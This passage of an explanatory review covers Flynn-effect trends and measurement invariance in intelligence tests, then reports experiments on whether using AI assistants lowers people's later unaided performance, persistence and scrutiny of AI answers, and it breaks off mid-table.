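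Loadings make it possible to check whether a rise in *g* could explain a rise in scores. Suppose a matrix test has a loading of 0.7, a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, and matrix scores rise by 0.6 standard deviations over a generation. If *g* caused the whole rise, it must have gone up by 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86 standard deviations. Vocabulary scores should then have risen by 0.8 × 0.86, or about 0.69. If they rose by only 0.1, a rise in *g* alone could not explain both changes.

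| | Matrix test | Vocabulary test |
|---|---|---|
| Loading on *g* | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Actual rise | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Expected rise if *g* caused the whole matrix gain | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Expected rise if *g* caused the whole vocabulary gain | 0.09 | 0.10 |

If a rise in *g* explained the whole vocabulary gain, it would be 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.125. That would lift the matrix score by about 0.09, leaving a gain of 0.51 that is specific to the matrix test. For example, people may have become more used to that kind of puzzle.

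A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in all the groups or generations compared. Two people with the same *g* then have the same expected score, whenever they were born. The matrix test in this example lacks measurement invariance, because the younger of two people with the same *g* would score about half a standard deviation higher. The test may still rank people of one generation fairly, but a psychologist who used it to compare generations would mistake the change in puzzle-solving for a change in general intelligence.

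The calculation assumes that nothing else held vocabulary scores down. If the test contains words that have dropped out of use, *g* could have risen by more than 0.125 without the vocabulary scores reflecting it. Two tests are too few to detect this, so researchers prefer to use many tests and to check whether individual questions have become easier or harder relative to the others.

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues applied this check to five data sets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, and concluded that the tests did not measure intelligence in the same way across generations. The same problem can make intelligence seem to decline when it hasn't. A 2015 report found that French adults had done worse on an intelligence test in 2009 than in 1999, but a later analysis attributed the fall to questions whose difficulty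 had changed.

### Whether general intelligence rose

The Norwegian army's test has stayed the same since 1954 and has three parts: figure matrices, word similarities and mathematics. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) examined each part separately. Scores rose until 1993, when men born in 1975 were about 18. Most of the gain came from the matrices, while the later decline came mainly from word similarities and mathematics. Neither the rise nor the fall followed the pattern that a change in *g* would produce.

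Describing the Norwegian record as one ability that rose and then fell is therefore misleading. RiotIQ's *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a commentary posted on a test company's forum, notes that matrix scores have held steady over the past generation, while mathematics scores are now lower than in 1957. It also reports that Nordmo and colleagues attribute the falls to the word test's language having become antiquated and to Norwegian schools having moved from calculating by hand towards teaching concepts. These explanations fit Bratsberg and Rogeberg's results, because younger brothers would have had the newer lessons and heard less of the old vocabulary.

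The pseudonymous blogger Cremieux, in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*, draws the stronger conclusion that the population's intelligence has hardly changed. The evidence does not establish this. If a test measures different things in different generations, researchers cannot use it to work out how much *g* has changed, or whether it has changed at all.

*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that the general factor rose by about 3.1 points per decade of birth, close to Flynn's original figure. It used scores from 1,187 twins in the Louisville, Kentucky, area who took one or more of three successive versions of a children's intelligence test between 1957 and 1999. Most took the test several times between the ages of 7 and 15.

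Giangrande and colleagues then checked whether scores on each of 11 subtests had risen in proportion to the subtest's loading on the general factor, and eight had not. Several practical subtests, such as putting pictures in order to tell a story, had risen by more than the general factor predicted, and some verbal ones had risen by less. Vocabulary rose by about 3.3 points a decade less than predicted, so it barely rose at all.

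This study gives Flynn's explanation mixed support. Scores for saying what two things have in common rose by about 3.6 points a decade, while vocabulary and arithmetic scores showed no clear rise across birth cohorts. This fits the idea that people learned to classify without becoming much more knowledgeable or better at arithmetic. However, the largest gain, 5.2 points, was in quickly copying symbols according to a code, which involves hardly any classification or hypothetical thought. Scores on questions about everyday social situations also rose by about 5 points.

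Nordmo and colleagues found that *g* did not drive the changes in Norway, while Giangrande and colleagues found a clear rise in *g* with many departures from it. Part of the disagreement comes from their methods. Giangrande and colleagues began with a model in which every subtest rises in proportion to its loading, so a general rise in scores shows up as a rise in *g*. They then let one subtest at a time depart from this pattern while holding the other ten to it. They also assumed measurement invariance without testing it, and their model of *g* fitted the data poorly by most of the usual statistical standards. Nordmo and colleagues tested invariance directly but had only three kinds of task, two of which may have suffered from changes in language and teaching. The samples also differed, with Giangrande and colleagues studying American children and Nordmo and colleagues studying young Norwegian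 men.

They agree that different kinds of score moved by different amounts, and that *g* alone cannot explain this. How much *g* itself rose is uncertain. Giangrande and colleagues also object to critics who call gains "hollow" when they don't correlate with *g*. The damage from iodine deficiency or a brain injury doesn't correlate with *g* either, and nobody calls that damage unimportant. The objection is reasonable, because somebody who has become much better at spotting abstract patterns can do something their grandparents could not, even if their vocabulary is no larger.

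### Recent gains and losses in Germany and Austria

Scores have also fallen outside Norway. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites a synthesis that found declines in 13 countries. Most of these findings rest on older data, but two recent studies from neighbouring countries cover the years when smartphones spread and reached opposite results.

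In *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) analysed tests that 19,474 German pupils, aged about 15, took alongside the international PISA school survey. Each question showed three geometric figures, and pupils had to work out the rule and choose the pieces that continued the sequence. Scores fell by about 5 points a decade, although this kind of task had shown the largest gains in the twentieth century.

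Most of the fall, about 4 to 5 points, came between 2012 and 2018, with only about one more point lost by 2022. Pupils took the test on paper in 2012 and on computers in 2018 and 2022, so the largest drop coincided with the change of format. Oberleiter and colleagues tested for measurement invariance and concluded that the format was not responsible, because the questions had kept their relative difficulty. This check can detect a format that makes some questions harder than others. But if working on a screen made all 16 questions harder to about the same degree, the check could not distinguish that from a fall in ability. The German result is therefore less secure than the sample size suggests.

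*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) compared groups tested in Austria around 2005, 2011 and 2018, with a total of 1,392 people aged 14 to 85. Scores rose on all six subtests, by between 0.21 and 0.91 standard deviations. The largest gains were in completing number series and solving arithmetic word problems, followed by verbal analogies.

These groups were much smaller than the German ones, and the earliest did not match the population in age and sex. It is also unclear whether the test was invariant over the full period. The paper's results section says it was, but its methods section says the researchers lacked the 2005 group's answers to individual questions, so they could check only the two later groups. A rise between 2005 and 2018 is therefore less certain than one between 2011 and 2018.

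Both research teams, which share members, suspect that people are becoming more specialised. If someone who is good with numbers no longer needs to be good with words, the correlations between tests should weaken, and some scores could rise while others fall. In Austria the correlations weakened slightly, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. Oberleiter and colleagues recognise that specialisation alone would not explain why German pupils got worse at figures.

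Flynn's explanation also allows for losses, since people can stop practising habits they once acquired. In 2018 Flynn and Michael Shayer surveyed declines in several countries, including results from tests of how children's reasoning develops. The blog Conversable Economist (2019) quotes their warning that large losses at the formal level, where pupils reason about abstract possibilities, may accompany gains at the concrete level. In that case, a combined score might hardly change.

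### Calculators, screens and the timing of the changes

These studies show that surroundings can greatly change how well people do on reasoning tests. Genes change too slowly to explain a change of 29 points in a century, and in Norway brothers with the same parents scored differently depending on when they were born. Unaided reasoning is therefore not fixed by nature, and tools could affect it.

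It is much harder to connect any of the changes to a particular tool. Modern electronic tools cannot have started the rise, which was fastest in the 1920s and 1930s, some forty years before pocket calculators. Pietschnig and Voracek also point to large gains where people had little access to technology, such as in rural Kenya. Writing and printed diagrams may have contributed, but they mostly spread with schooling.

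The Norwegian decline also began too early for search engines or smartphones to have started it. Scores began to fall after 1993, five years before Google existed and well before the smartphone. Search engines and phones may still have prolonged the fall.

Calculators are a more plausible cause, at least of the fall in mathematics scores. The review of Nordic military testing reports that Storsve and colleagues attributed Norway's decline to social and technological changes, including reliance on digital aids for calculation. This agrees with the experiments in which people who used a calculator missed practice and remembered fewer answers. Nordmo and colleagues' explanation, that schools had shifted from hand calculation to concepts, is hard to separate from this one because the shift was easier once every pupil had a calculator. In either case, people would have lost a skill they had stopped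 practising, and the steady matrix scores give no sign of a wider loss. In Austria, however, number series and arithmetic problems showed the largest gains at a time when almost everyone had a calculator.

Oberleiter and colleagues suggest that German scores may have fallen because pupils with phones and tablets spend less time reading maps, solving puzzles and drawing. They present this as speculation, and they had no data on how pupils used their phones. If phones were the cause, it is also a little odd that scores fell much less after 2018, when pupils had had phones for longer.

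None of these studies compares people who had a tool with similar people who did not, because everyone in a generation gets calculators or search engines at roughly the same time, along with new lessons, jobs and entertainment. The Norwegian school reform was informative because it reached some areas years before others, and researchers could use the uneven spread of a technology in the same way. Hernæs, Markussen and Røed did this in 2019 with cable television in Norway, and found that boys with more access to commercial channels later got lower scores at conscription. Television is mostly entertainment and does no mental work for the viewer, so we cannot infer from this result what calculators or search engines do. A similar study of home computers or fast internet connections would be more relevant. It would need to report each kind of test separately, because in Norway a single average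 made steady matrix scores and falling mathematics scores look like a general decline.

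## Performance after AI assistance is taken away

AI assistants are still new enough, unlike calculators and search engines, that researchers can decide who uses one and then test everybody without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey.

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic the class had already covered. The pupils then practised on a set of problems and took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had a version that contained the teachers' solutions and had instructions to give hints instead of answers.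 The school assigns pupils to ordinary classes at random, so the three groups should have been similar at the start.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64 | 32 |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice and 17% lower in the exam, a difference of about 5 points out of 100, or 0.19 standard deviations. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher than the control group in practice and about the same in the exam.

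The pupils misjudged what they had learned. Those who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those who used the version that gave hints thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't.

Bad answers could have caused some of the harm. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the ordinary chatbot answered it correctly only 51% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, checked whether pupils lost more in the exam on the kinds of problem that the chatbot tended to get wrong. The chatbot's logical errors badly hurt pupils' practice scores but made little difference to their exam scores. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the harm came mainly from pupils using the chatbot as a crutch. Because the two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in giving hints, comparing them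 cannot show what effect the hints alone had.

The results do not show that AI made these pupils worse at mathematics. People might score badly after losing an AI assistant for three reasons. They may never have acquired the skill, because the AI did the work they would have learned from. They may have lost a skill they once had. Or they may be as capable as before but put in less effort.

Missed practice is the most likely reason the pupils in the Turkish school did worse once the AI was taken away. They took the exam in the same session, on the kind of problem they had just practised, and it counted towards their grades, so they had a reason to try. A pupil can make up missed practice the following week. It is more dangerous when a doctor or pilot loses a skill, because colleagues will assume they still have it.

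### Learning something new with AI help

Adults at work can miss practice too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). Both are researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers completed two coding tasks with the library, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a quiz. The AI group scored 50% and the control group 67%. The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

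The newsletter Engineer's Codex reports a gap in quiz scores of 0.74 standard deviations, but each group had only 26 people, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people need to check AI-written code. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the control group ran into more errors while coding and apparently learned from them.

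The gap with the control group was larger for the engineers than for the Turkish pupils, although reports often give both as 17%. The engineers scored 17 points lower, which is a quarter of their control group's score. The Turkish pupils scored 17% lower, a difference of about 5 points out of 100.

Unlike the engineers, participants in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) lost points when they asked for help. The 124 participants solved puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without help available, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the right place for one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points for some people and 0.18 for others.

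People asked for help about twice as often when it was cheap. Between the opening and closing phases, the group without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66, and the group with cheap help by 1.32. This order is consistent with help displacing practice, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help was significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%, even on a test that looked only for a difference in the predicted direction. All three groups ended up equally accurate, but the group that had had cheap help took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

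People who asked for help also did worse afterwards than people who did not, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Wu and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that adjusts for initial ability. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while how often they asked made no clear difference. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier puzzle study, found that heavy users of AI fell behind comparable people who did not use it, while light users kept up.

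The puzzle results also show why a manager or teacher should not judge people's skill from their work with AI. When Wu and colleagues predicted each person's speed in the last phase from their speed in the middle one, they overestimated the speed of people who had used AI and underestimated the speed of those who had not.

AI assistants also summarise information that people would otherwise have to find and piece together. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) had people learn about a topic from either an AI summary or ordinary web links, then write advice about it for someone else. People who read the summary wrote shorter and less original advice, and readers were less inclined to follow it. This happened even when both groups had seen the same facts.

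That result is a little surprising, because Fisher, Smiley and Grillo had found that people who searched for information scored lower on a quiz than people who received it directly, and a reader of an AI summary also receives it directly. But their quiz tested whether people remembered facts, while Melumad and Yun had people write advice, which also depends on how much effort they put in. Melumad and Yun's participants said they felt less invested in their advice after reading a summary, so they may have learned less, tried less hard, or both.

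### Giving up sooner

Researchers can measure effort separately by letting people give up. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 354 American adults online to solve fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. It was given each problem and its solution, so a participant could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

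On the last three problems, people who had been given the AI solved 57% and the control group solved 74%, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The AI group also skipped more of these problems (20% versus 11%).

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. They had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who could not do fractions. But people in the AI group who could not do fractions could still solve three with GPT-5. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

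They corrected this in a second experiment, with 667 people, by giving everyone a short test before the AI appeared and using the results to decide whom to exclude. The gap narrowed to 0.20 standard deviations, with the AI group answering 71% correctly and the control group 77%. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems (10%, against 7%), but this difference could be due to chance. A third experiment used eight reading comprehension questions, and the AI group had the AI for only the first five. Among the 168 people analyzed, the AI group answered 76% of the last three questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

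In both fraction experiments, the AI group's extra skipping can explain at most roughly half of the gap in problems solved. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and the difference in skipping was about half the difference in problems solved (9 points out of 17, and 3 out of 6). Some people may have answered carelessly instead of skipping, which would also be a loss of effort. Others had missed practice. One of the three final problems was identical to one from the practice phase, so anybody who had worked it out the first time had an advantage over somebody who had copied the answer.

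Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the AI.

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, no AI available | – | 77% |

People chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints does not. The 89% shows how much that choice matters. People who ignored the AI had practised under almost the same conditions as the control group, yet they did much better. They were probably keener to do the problems themselves, in a way that the opening test did not pick up. If so, the people who asked for answers were probably less keen from the start, and that, rather than the AI, explains some of their shortfall.

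Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. Someone who has been getting answers in seconds may feel that a problem is taking too long, and someone who has not struggled with any problems may not realise they could solve them. The experiments tested neither idea. People may also just have been annoyed that the assistant had vanished. The control group in the second experiment lost a sidebar too, but it contained only worked solutions they had already seen, a much smaller loss. With no money at stake, annoyance might be enough to make people skip a problem, though it would probably matter less in an exam or at work.

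### Whether experienced people lose skills

None of these experiments shows people losing a skill they already had. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals now use AI that points out possible growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how often doctors working without AI found adenomas before and after their hospitals introduced it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) gives the rates as 28.4% before and 22.4% after.

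If AI caused this decline, about six in every hundred patients had adenomas that doctors missed but would once have found. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign AI to some hospitals and withhold it from others, so other changes over the same period could be responsible. The later patients may have been younger or healthier, with fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Comparing these hospitals over the same months with others that had not yet introduced AI would help rule out some of these explanations.

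Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to having growths pointed out may search the screen less carefully when the AI is off, and might go back to searching properly after a few weeks without it. The detection rates don't show whether doctors could no longer recognise adenomas or had stopped looking as hard. The patient is no better off either way, but the hospital would need to know, because retraining would help only if doctors had lost the ability to recognise adenomas.

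Skills fade when people stop using them. Trattner cites research on airline pilots in automated cockpits, whose rarely practised skills had declined, especially mental ones such as navigation and remembering procedures. This makes the worrying interpretation of the colonoscopy results more plausible, but it is far from showing that a particular AI system has made a particular group of doctors less skilled.

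### Brain activity during AI use

Newspapers have reported one small study as evidence that ChatGPT weakens the brain. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded people's brain activity with scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) while they wrote essays. People who wrote with ChatGPT had less closely connected signals between different parts of the brain and were worse at recalling what their own essays argued.

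The recordings are good evidence that writing with ChatGPT is a different mental activity from writing without it, and probably a less demanding one. The memory result is also consistent with the generation effect. But the researchers recorded people while they were using the tool, so the recordings only show its effect during use. Someone using a calculator would presumably also show less activity than someone doing long multiplication, and that wouldn't be a sign of damage.

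To find a lasting change, researchers would have to record both groups later, doing the same task without AI. Some of Kosmyna's participants switched to writing without ChatGPT in a later session, but they were too few to support a firm conclusion. The paper's subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt", which goes well beyond what the recordings can establish.

### Experiments that found no harm

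People do not always do worse after losing an AI assistant. In *Learning with AI Assistance*, Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024) had 189 people play a 16-minute computer game, steering a square to intercept moving objects with different point values. A planning program suggested where to click next, but some players had its suggestions only for the first half of the game. The suggestions improved scores while they were visible, but the researchers found no sign that players who lost them had become better or worse at playing alone.

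One likely reason is that players kept practising while they had the program's help. It suggested one move at a time, and they still had to watch the objects and make every click. The study was also fairly small, with 48 people in the group that lost its suggestions and 48 in the group that never had any, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.20 standard deviations in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

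Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technology, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some students could use any AI tool, and their computers were already logged in to ChatGPT. The others could use only ordinary sources such as websites. Everyone then took a test without help, and almost all of them returned about a week later to take another test and write another essay, again without help.

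On the immediate test, students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The AI group was also more likely to break the test's rules, for example by looking things up. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this rule-breaking accounts for at most about a third of the gain. A week later the AI group was still 5.1 points (0.27 standard deviations) ahead. Their second essays were better written and more relevant to the question, but the differences in accuracy, evidence and organisation could have been due to chance.

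The most likely reason these students did better and the Turkish pupils did worse is that the AI replaced different parts of their work. The Turkish exam tested problem solving, which the chatbot had been doing for the pupils. The Middlebury tests covered facts and concepts. Students with AI most often asked it for explanations, and they spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, which was better preparation for such tests.

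Contractor and Reyes also divided the students who used AI by how they used it. A week later, those who mainly had it explain things kept a gain of 0.29 standard deviations, and those who mainly had it write for them kept 0.19. Neither gain is clearly different from zero, and the two are too close to show that one way of using AI was better for remembering facts. The essay results are more consistent with the idea that how students use AI matters. Students who had AI write for them produced much better essays than the control group while they had it, but the advantage disappeared when they wrote alone.

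The experiment also kept study time about the same for everyone, because each person had 35 minutes and most used nearly all of it. Outside a laboratory, many students use AI to finish sooner, so Contractor and Reyes say their results do not mean that AI will raise learning overall.

They also put their result alongside 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments on AI and learning, and calculated an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. That is more encouraging than the headlines, but many of those experiments tested AI tutors built to teach, so the average is a poor guide to what happens when people use a chatbot to get their work done.

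### How long the effects last

In most of these experiments, people took the unaided test within minutes of using the AI.

| Task in the randomised experiment | People | Time before the unaided test | Effect of having had AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, ordinary chatbot | Nearly 1,000 in all groups | Same session | −0.19 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | None | −0.20 |
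| Reading comprehension | 168 | None | −0.42 |
| New programming library | 52 | Soon after | −0.74 |
| Unfamiliar technology | 211 | Soon after | +0.27 |
| Unfamiliar technology, later test | 204 | One week | +0.27 |

An immediate test could exaggerate the harm or understate it. Annoyance at losing the assistant should pass, and people who missed an hour of practice can catch up. But practice that feels easy often produces good results on the day and poor memory later, so a group that practised with AI might fall further behind after a month. A 15-minute experiment also cannot show what happens to someone who uses AI every day for years.

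Tests after a longer delay have given mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite two, one on writing cover letters after 24 hours and one on modifying computer code after a week. In both, people who had used AI did better by 0.41 standard deviations. But in a 2025 randomised trial by André Barcaui, undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for their coursework remembered less of the material 45 days later. Liu and colleagues cite this trial as evidence of a lasting loss. The trial suggests that the harm can outlast the session, but it tested memory of one body of material, so it does not show that the students had become worse at learning or reasoning.

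Poulidis and colleagues (2025) followed chess students through a 12-week training programme. Some could ask an AI for help whenever they wanted, while others got tips only at moments the system chose. The first group asked for help about 5 times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. They knew this was bad for them, and one said in an interview, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on."

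Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who could ask for AI help whenever they liked learned less, and that the difference was still there weeks after the training ended. Both groups had AI help, so the result doesn't show whether either would have learned more without it. The rise from 5 requests to 11 may be the more important finding, because a short experiment would have missed it. If people lean on AI more as they get used to it, studies of first-time use will underestimate how much practice people eventually give up.

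A four-week study tested a skill closer to everyday reasoning, telling real news from fake. According to the MIT Media Lab, people in each of three sessions judged some news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged new items alone. The chatbot helped during the conversation. Trattner reports that people's judgements before they talked to it did not detectably improve over the four weeks, and that their accuracy on the new items fell. No group judged news for four weeks without a chatbot, so boredom or harder items could explain the fall. The lack of improvement is still disappointing, because the participants had repeatedly seen an AI discuss the evidence.

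The longest record comes from a county in central China. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) combines up to 30 months of homework and exam results for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 with survey answers on when each pupil started using AI. It compares the change in pupils' scores after they started using AI with the change among pupils who never used it.

After about six months of AI use, pupils' homework scores were 18% higher and an assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college, which cover several years of work, fell more slowly. Among pupils who had used AI for two years or more, scores were 24% lower in the high school exam and 18% lower in the college exam. Most of the loss occurred among the roughly four in five users who did their homework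 so quickly and so well that AI had probably done it. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

These effects are very large. A 20% fall was equivalent to 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil down to about the bottom 8%. This is partly because each pupil's marks were averaged over seven to nine subjects, and these averages vary less between pupils than marks in a single subject do. Measured against the spread in a single subject, the effect would be about half as large, which is still several times what Bastani and colleagues found.

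Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, and some may have turned to it because they had stopped caring about school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that users and non-users had almost identical scores until the users started, and that only five pupils who were not using AI saw their scores fall by more than 20% in six months. This reply is strong for the monthly exams but weaker for the entrance exams, which each pupil had taken only once or twice, so the researchers could not check whether the two groups' scores had followed the same trend beforehand. The starting dates also rely on pupils' memories, although teachers had told them to look up when they registered.

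The pattern fits missed practice better than a loss of ability. Pupils who still did their own homework were mostly unharmed, and the entrance exam scores fell gradually, as they would if pupils had learned the older material well and the newer material badly. But a pupil who has not learned last year's algebra will find this year's harder, so the effects of missed practice can accumulate and become hard to correct. These pupils were still using AI for their homework when they took the exams, so we can't tell from their scores how much they would recover if they stopped.

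## How well people judge what AI tells them

Unlike students in a closed-book exam, most adults who use AI at work will have the assistant with them, and their remaining task will be to judge what it produces. This is harder than judging a calculator's answer. Someone with a calculator has already decided which sum to do, and a rough estimate will expose most large mistakes, although many students given a rigged calculator accepted its answers without estimating. An AI assistant also chooses the method and gives reasons for its conclusion, so a wrong answer comes with an argument that it is right. To find the flaw, a user may need the same skill they hoped the assistant would supply.

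### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how often people accept AI's answers to questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people are asked the price of the ball. Many people first think of 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

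In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions in a laboratory. A third had no AI, and the rest could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o, a 2024 model) alongside each question. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. A later experiment repeated this online and offered some participants a reward for each correct answer and immediate feedback.

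| Correct answers | No AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People in the first experiment opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of the AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep reasoning about the result.

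The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Correct AI answers helped more than wrong ones hurt, so people with access to an assistant that was wrong half the time still did slightly better on average (about 51%) than people without one. Someone who could neither solve these problems nor check the answers would have lost nothing by copying every answer the AI gave. But an answer like 10 cents takes only a few seconds to check, and most people who saw a wrong answer did not correct it.

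Shaw and Nave also had to infer what people were thinking from what they typed. Someone who read the AI's explanation carefully and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. Current assistants would rarely get such questions wrong unless instructed to, so the experiments show how people respond to errors but not how often they will encounter them.

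People with access to the AI were more confident in their answers than those without it (77% compared with 65%), and this gap was much larger than the gap in accuracy. Their confidence did not reliably fall when the AI had given them more wrong answers. People who have just used a search engine similarly overrate their own knowledge.

### Time pressure, rewards and individual differences

In another experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. The limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33% on questions without AI. Among people who used the AI at least twice, those with the limit got 71% right when the AI was correct and 12% right when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for those without the limit. A correct AI more than made up for the lack of time, but people chose whether to use it, so those who did may have differed from the others. People followed wrong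 advice about equally often with and without the limit.

Rewards and feedback had a larger effect. People who received both rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% for people who received neither. Shaw and Nave conclude that this combination reduces cognitive surrender. But the table shows that it raised accuracy even more on questions without AI. A wrong answer from the AI lowered accuracy by about 12 points without rewards and feedback and by about 19 points with them. That increase could be due to chance, since each person answered only one question without AI, but there is no sign that wrong answers did less harm. People seem to have tried harder in general. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback, which revealed that the AI was unreliable faster than most users would find out in ordinary life.

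People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking, or did well on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, were less likely to do so. Across all the experiments, with 1,372 people, the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it were about 4.4 times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust. But people rated their trust after answering the questions, so some may have reported trusting the AI because they had just relied on it.

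### Whether help with checking teaches people to check

People who check claims with an AI assistant might learn how to check, or they might learn only its verdicts. To tell these apart, Trattner proposes measuring two differences in accuracy:

- **Epistemic transfer effect:** later unaided accuracy after practising with AI, minus later unaided accuracy after some other activity.
- **Tool-removal cost:** current accuracy with the tool, minus current accuracy without it, among people who have had the same practice.

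These are the effect of a tool and the effect with a tool, applied to checking claims. The later test has to use new claims, because people may remember the verdict on an old one. Trattner also recommends two control groups, one that practises checking without AI and one that does something unrelated, since people who practised with AI might do better than the second group but only as well as the first. Trattner uses the term "verification on loan" for the pattern in which they match the first group on the later test but score higher while they have the tool.

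Trattner proposed this framework partly because of the four-week experiment on telling real news from fake. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results for the 67 people who completed sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 points. Accuracy at the start of the session, before any help, was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the margin of error ran from a 15-point fall to a 2-point rise. Accuracy on new items straight after the conversations fell by 15.3 points over the same period.

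The fall in accuracy came almost entirely from fake items. Participants did not get more of the real items right, as they should have if they had just become readier to call everything real. But they judged these items at the end of a 40-minute session, after up to nine rounds of conversation about each of four others. Accuracy at the start of the sessions did not fall comparably, so tiredness or a temporary habit of waiting for the chatbot seems more likely than a lost skill. Rani and colleagues suggest much the same, although they also warn that AI may damage people's long-term ability. Their results do not establish this, because the study had no group without AI. Eighteen of the 67 participants went from doubting that the chatbot was teaching them anything to believing that it was, although the group as a whole had not improved.

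In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) came closer to Trattner's design. They randomly assigned 640 American adults to get an AI verdict with evidence, explore the evidence with AI guidance, or read unrelated news. They later recruited another 321 people, who searched for evidence themselves. About ten days afterwards, everyone who returned judged five new claims without AI.

| Group | Accuracy just after the task | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
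|---|---|---|
| AI verdict with evidence | 84.0% | 60.8% |
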